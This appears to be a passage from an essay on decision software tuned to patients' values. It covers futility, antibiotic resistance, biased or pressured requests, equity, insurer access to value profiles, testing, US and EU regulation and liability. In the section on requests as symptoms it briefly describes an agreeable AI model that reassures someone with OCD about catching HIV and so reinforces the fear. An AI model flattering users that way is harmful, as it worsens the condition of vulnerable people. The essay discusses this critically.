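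Predictions of futility can also be self-fulfilling. If doctors usually stop treating patients with a certain brain injury, the records will show that such patients die, and a model trained on those records will predict death with high confidence. Prince and colleagues suggest giving less weight to outcomes that followed a decision to stop treatment. This would help, but it would leave little data about the patients for whom the prediction matters most.

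They also suggest surveying the local public about when treatment is worth continuing, so that software could compare a family's view with the results. This would be more open than leaving the decision to one doctor. However, a view can be rare without being unreasonable, and a family from a small religious group might fail the comparison every time. It would be safer to use surveys only to widen the limits, so that the system keeps a treatment on the list if a fair number of people would want it.

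Legal limits on a patient's say over treatment differ from place to place. According to Prince and colleagues, Texas lets doctors withdraw treatment they consider futile after consulting an ethics committee. In Canada, doctors can't unilaterally withdraw treatment that might sustain life, and the final authority is an independent board or the person deciding for the patient. Software that applied the same limit everywhere would be wrong about the law in one of these places.

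### Harm to other people

Every course of antibiotics helps resistant bacteria spread, which makes infections harder to treat in other people. Suppose a man with a bad cough has a 20% chance of a bacterial infection. He counts the side effects of a needless course as 1 unit of harm and the benefit of treating a real bacterial infection as 10. By his own values, a prescription is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units, so he should have it.

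A system can include other people by adding a fixed cost, *S*, for the harm that each course does to them. The prescription is then justified only when

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*H* + *S*

If *S* is 1.5, the prescription is worth −0.3 units, and the man's threshold rises from 9 to 23%. He can set *B* and *H*, but a public body has to set *S*, because he has no authority to decide how much other people's infections matter. He could still get the prescription by claiming that relief from his cough is worth 100 units, so the system would also need a minimum probability of bacterial infection that no patient can lower.

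One objection to a fixed limit is that a single course of antibiotics makes almost no difference to resistance, so refusing it harms a patient for very little gain. That is true of each course, but the same argument would justify every course. A better objection is that nearly every medical choice affects somebody else. A woman who chooses to die at home may exhaust the daughter who looks after her, and few people would let software overrule her for that reason. But unlike the people who will catch resistant infections, the daughter can take part in the conversation and say what she can manage. The case for a fixed limit is strongest when the harm is serious and the people who suffer it have no say.

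### Prejudice, pressure and illness

A patient might ask a referral system to leave out surgeons of a particular ethnicity. If the hospital's software complied, the hospital would be discriminating for the patient. But a rape survivor may ask for a female doctor, and a man who speaks little English may want a doctor who shares his language. Software that blocked every request about a clinician's identity would fail them both. A software setting doesn't show why a patient chose it, so a person should handle these requests.

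Prejudice can also affect what people want for themselves. A man may refuse a colostomy because people with colostomies disgust him. The system can show him how they rate their own lives, but if he still refuses, the decision is his.

Pressure is harder to detect. Suppose an 80-year-old woman's answers in a consent application put comfort far ahead of survival because she doesn't want to be a burden. Her son sat next to her while she answered, or perhaps typed the answers himself. He may have pressured her, but many people sincerely care about sparing their families, and relational accounts of autonomy treat such values as no less their own. The clinician can ask her again in private, including whether she would still choose comfort if her family were glad to look after her.

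Lack of money can also distort patients' answers. In *Ethical Considerations in the Design and Conduct of Clinical Trials* (Youssef, Nichol and colleagues, 2024), 11 investigators discussed trials of AI that screens people with diabetes for eye disease. One mentioned patients who could not afford $60 a month for eye drops. If a patient turns down the drops for that reason, her refusal reflects her budget, not how much she values her sight. A system that took it as a sign that she cares little about her sight would keep giving her the wrong advice even after someone offered to pay for the drops.

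A request can also be a symptom. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* gives the example of someone who fears catching HIV from a door handle. An agreeable model may list unlikely ways this could happen and reassure the person, which can reinforce the fear that treatment is supposed to weaken. But doctors can dismiss any choice they disagree with as a symptom. The law in England and Wales presumes that adults can decide for themselves, and does not treat an unwise decision as proof that they can't. A system that detects a warning sign should tell the clinician rather than quietly change the patient's weights.

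### Who gains most?

The pianist can explain exactly what she wants, but another patient with the same cancer may be too tired, too frightened or not fluent enough to do so. Suppose 70% of patients who can explain their values now get treatment that fits those values, compared with 50% of patients who can't. If tuning the system to each patient raises these figures to 90% and 55%, both groups are better off, but the gap between them grows from 20 to 35 percentage points.

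Refusing to introduce the system would keep the gap smaller only by leaving both groups worse off, which is a poor way to achieve equality. This argument for introducing it is weaker if the extra conversations take staff time away from patients who need more help. However, a system that asks everyone what they want could help quieter patients more, because confident patients already tell their doctors.

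There is little evidence on which of these will happen. One investigator interviewed by Youssef and colleagues worried that people who rarely attend diabetes appointments would miss AI screening, even though they are at higher risk of eye disease. Tuning could also fail to reach these people. Interpreters and spoken questions would help some of them, but many will never state their values, so how well they fare depends mostly on the defaults.

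### What could an insurer do with a value profile?

The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ, 2024) says that patients' preferences are often hard to find in the free text of their records. It wants preferences recorded in standard codes so that different systems can share and use them. This would help a patient who arrives unconscious at an unfamiliar hospital, but it would also let an insurer search for everyone who would accept a shorter life in exchange for comfort.

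An insurer that knew this about the pianist might resist paying for the stronger drug if she later changed her mind. A hospital that earns money from each scan could advertise scans to women like Sara, whose profile shows that she would accept many needless biopsies to catch one cancer. Insurers already use AI to help decide what to pay for. Healthcare Innovation's *Why Value Alignment Is Becoming Healthcare AI’s Defining Issue* reports that Elevance Health automates part of this process and has people review denials. Elevance doesn't need value profiles for this, but shared records could give it access to them.

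US privacy law gives limited protection here. HIPAA, the main federal law on medical privacy, lets hospitals share records for treatment and payment without asking the patient each time. It generally doesn't cover a chatbot she uses on her own. EU law gives health data stronger protection. Hospitals could go further than either by keeping value profiles separate from billing, so an insurer sees which drug the doctor prescribed but not the value weights that informed the choice.

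### Testing a system with many settings

A system's rates of missed disease and false alarms depend on its threshold. In this invented example, software screens 10,000 women, 100 of whom have breast cancer, at the thresholds that suited Sara, Mei and Ruth.

| Threshold | Women recalled | Cancers found | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,000 | 91 | 9 | 909 |
| 10% | 300 | 70 | 30 | 230 |
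| 20% | 100 | 40 | 60 | 60 |

A hospital that tested the software only at the 10% setting would report that the software finds 70% of cancers. Ruth would be using the same software at a setting that finds 40%. She may be content with the lower rate, but she should know about it.

Developers can still test a system that adapts to each patient's values. If the software produces a probability, decision curves can evaluate it at every threshold using one set of scans. Systems with several weights are harder to test. Four outcomes with ten possible weights each give 10,000 combinations, and a patient can describe her values to a language model in any words. Developers can test the predictions and the weighting separately if a formula applies the weights, but if a language model does both at once, they can test only a sample of the possibilities.

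Tuning also makes results harder to interpret. If a system misses more cancers among women from one ethnic group, it may be less accurate for them, or they may have chosen higher thresholds. An auditor would have to compare women with the same settings to tell which. Average survival can also mislead, because it may fall when a system works properly and more patients receive the comfort-focused care they asked for. A trial would have to measure value congruence alongside survival.

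### What do regulators require?

In the US, much decision-support software is not legally a medical device. The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 29, 2026) explains the four conditions for this exemption. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must work from ordinary medical information. It must support, not replace, a health professional's judgement, and she must be able to review the basis for each recommendation so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software.

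The guidance, which is not binding, leaves room for value tuning. One of its examples is software that drafts treatment plans for people with cognitive impairment, using patient preferences among other inputs. The FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules against such software, as long as a professional reviews and finalises the plan. If the software gives a single recommendation, this policy applies only when just one option is clinically appropriate. Preference-sensitive decisions have several appropriate options, so a tuned system is more likely to qualify if it shows a ranked list. In another example, the doctor sees a ranked list of cancer drugs and the basis for the order. If the pianist's weights helped determine the order, they would presumably be part of that basis.

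Other tuned systems remain devices, including software that reads mammograms, software for urgent decisions that leave no time for review, and anything that gives recommendations directly to patients. The FDA chooses not to regulate some low-risk devices, but it would be hard to argue that a consent application that told the pianist which drug to take falls outside its authority.

The FDA has not decided how to regulate language models. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices, which contains 26 questions (Lenz, 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*). RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* reports that the agency is considering tests loosely modelled on how clinicians qualify. Such tests could check whether a model changes its advice when a patient's values change and keeps to the facts when the patient is mistaken. The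 discussion paper sets no policy, and comments closed on October 19.

In the EU, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is usually a medical device, and an outside body normally has to assess it before sale. The AI Act adds further duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and a statement of the system's accuracy. CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* (2026) reports that these duties now start on August 2, 2028 for AI in medical devices, after the Council approved a delay in June.

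How the two sets of rules will fit together is still unclear. The EU can now limit the AI Act where device law has similar requirements, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) notes that the European Commission has also proposed making device law the main framework. The requirement to state accuracy will be awkward to apply to a tuned system, since one figure can't describe all three thresholds in the table. Neither US nor EU rules settle whose values should determine how the options are ranked.

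### Who is liable when the clinician departs from the advice?

Suppose the software ranks the stronger drug first, the pianist chooses the gentler one to protect her hands, and her cancer returns after 14 months. Her husband sues the oncologist, and his lawyer finds a log entry showing that the oncologist overrode the recommendation.

There is little case law on this situation, so ordinary negligence rules are the best guide. A court would mainly ask whether the gentler drug was a reasonable treatment and whether the oncologist properly explained the risks and alternatives. If so, the software's ranking alone should not make her negligent. Competent adults can refuse treatment, even treatment that would save their lives, but they generally can't require a doctor to provide treatment she considers inappropriate. Honouring a patient's values is therefore a much weaker defence for a doctor who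 gave a useless drug because the patient demanded it.

The oncologist may still feel safer following the list, which would discourage her from adapting care to her patients. Good records would reduce that fear. AHRQ (2025) published a taxonomy of reasons for overriding recommendations from patient-centred software. A short note of what the pianist said, which options they discussed and why she chose the gentler drug would explain the override much better than a code alone.

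A value-tuned system could protect the oncologist further, because its log would record a recommendation that matched the pianist's stated values. But it would also make new errors possible, and a hospital that recorded someone else's answers as hers, or a developer whose formula reversed her weights, might share the blame. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so developers can be liable for defects even if nobody proves they were careless. The directive is due to apply to products put on the market after December 9, 2026.

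### Shared limits with personal tuning inside them

Most of these problems are reasons for a design with shared limits and personal tuning within them. The system first estimates what each option would do, using the same method for everyone. It then removes options that break a shared limit, and shows which limit each one breaks and who set it. The patient's weights rank the remaining options, starting from public defaults that the patient can change. The clinician checks the facts and makes sure the weights are the patient's own. Clinicians can decline to take part on grounds of conscience, but their own values don't affect the ranking.

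Much of the power in this design belongs to whoever sets the limits. A hospital could describe every expensive treatment as unreasonable and leave the patient to choose between two cheap ones, which would give the patient very little control despite the many settings. To prevent this, hospitals would have to publish the reason for each limit and allow appeals, and nobody who profits from a limit should decide it alone. It also seems right to keep an option on the list unless someone can justify removing it.

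The table applies the design to five decisions.

| Decision | What shared values settle | What the patient's values settle |
|---|---|---|
| Mammogram recall | The default threshold and the range on offer | Her threshold within that range |
| Late chemotherapy | Which drugs have a realistic chance of working, and which ones the health service funds | Whether the possible extra time is worth the side effects |
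| Antibiotic request | The weight given to resistance, and the minimum chance of bacterial infection | How much symptoms and side effects matter to him |
| Appointment slot | Who is seen first | Which of the available times and kinds of appointment suits her |
| Intensive-care bed | Who gets the last bed | Whether she wants intensive care, and when to stop |

**Mammogram recall** uses shared resources, although it looks like the most personal of the five. In the invented screening example, a threshold of 2% recalls more than three times as many women as one of 10%. If many women chose Sara's setting, others with more suspicious scans might wait longer for a biopsy. A screening programme could reasonably offer 2% when it has the capacity, and see the women at highest risk first. Whether it should refuse thresholds below 2%, or let Ruth choose one above 20%, is open to dispute.

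People are most likely to confuse "it won't work" with "it isn't worth it" when considering late chemotherapy. A drug with no realistic chance of shrinking the tumour need not be offered. If another drug has a 3% chance, one patient might want it in order to reach his daughter's wedding, while another would rather spend the time at home. The patient's values should decide, unless the drug costs too much for the health service, in which case the service should say so. Doctor and patient can sometimes narrow their disagreement by agreeing to stop if an early scan shows no response.

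The dispute over **an antibiotic request** is mostly about how large *S* should be. A high value protects future patients but leaves more people with untreated bacterial infections now. As a compromise, many patients could accept waiting a few days and taking the drug only if they get worse. The limit should matter much less for seriously ill patients, because treatment would help them far more.

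A system should be careful about using patients' stated values to decide who gets an appointment first. If patients who say they are desperate go first, others will learn to say the same, and an honest patient will lose her place to someone who exaggerates. Medical need is harder to fake, but it leaves out other effects of a delay, which may mean a week of worry for one patient and a lost job for another. Shared rules should settle whether such losses count and who would check them.

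A patient may decline the last intensive-care bed because of her values, but they can't give her priority over other patients. The hardest dispute is about how to measure benefit. Prince and colleagues note that critics consider cost-effectiveness unfair to older and disabled people. If a hospital ranks patients by expected quality-adjusted life-years and uses the public's ratings of quality of life, a disabled woman may lose the bed because other people rate her life lower than she does. Using her own rating would respect her view, but it would also reward anyone who reported a perfect life. Ranking patients only by their chance of survival avoids both problems but ignores how long they would live afterwards.
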